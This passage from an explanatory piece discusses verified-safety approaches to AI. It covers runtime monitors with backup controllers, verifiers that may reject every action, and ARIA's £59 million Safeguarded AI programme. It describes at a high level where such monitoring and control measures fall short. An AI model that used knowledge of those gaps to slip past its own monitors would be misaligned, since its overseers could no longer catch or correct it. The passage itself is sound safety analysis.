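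This reply is strongest for narrow tasks with known physics and a reliable backup. Allowing for more possible outcomes acts as a larger safety margin, and the verifier may then reject every action. The backup must also be able to recover after the monitor detects a problem, which is impossible if a vehicle is already travelling too fast on a wet road. For an AI system that advises millions of people, it is unclear what the backup would be or how to specify every unacceptable effect.

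The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. The agency planned to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to demonstrate them in specific industries before attempting anything more general. The quadrotor benchmark is still much smaller in scale than a general AI system.
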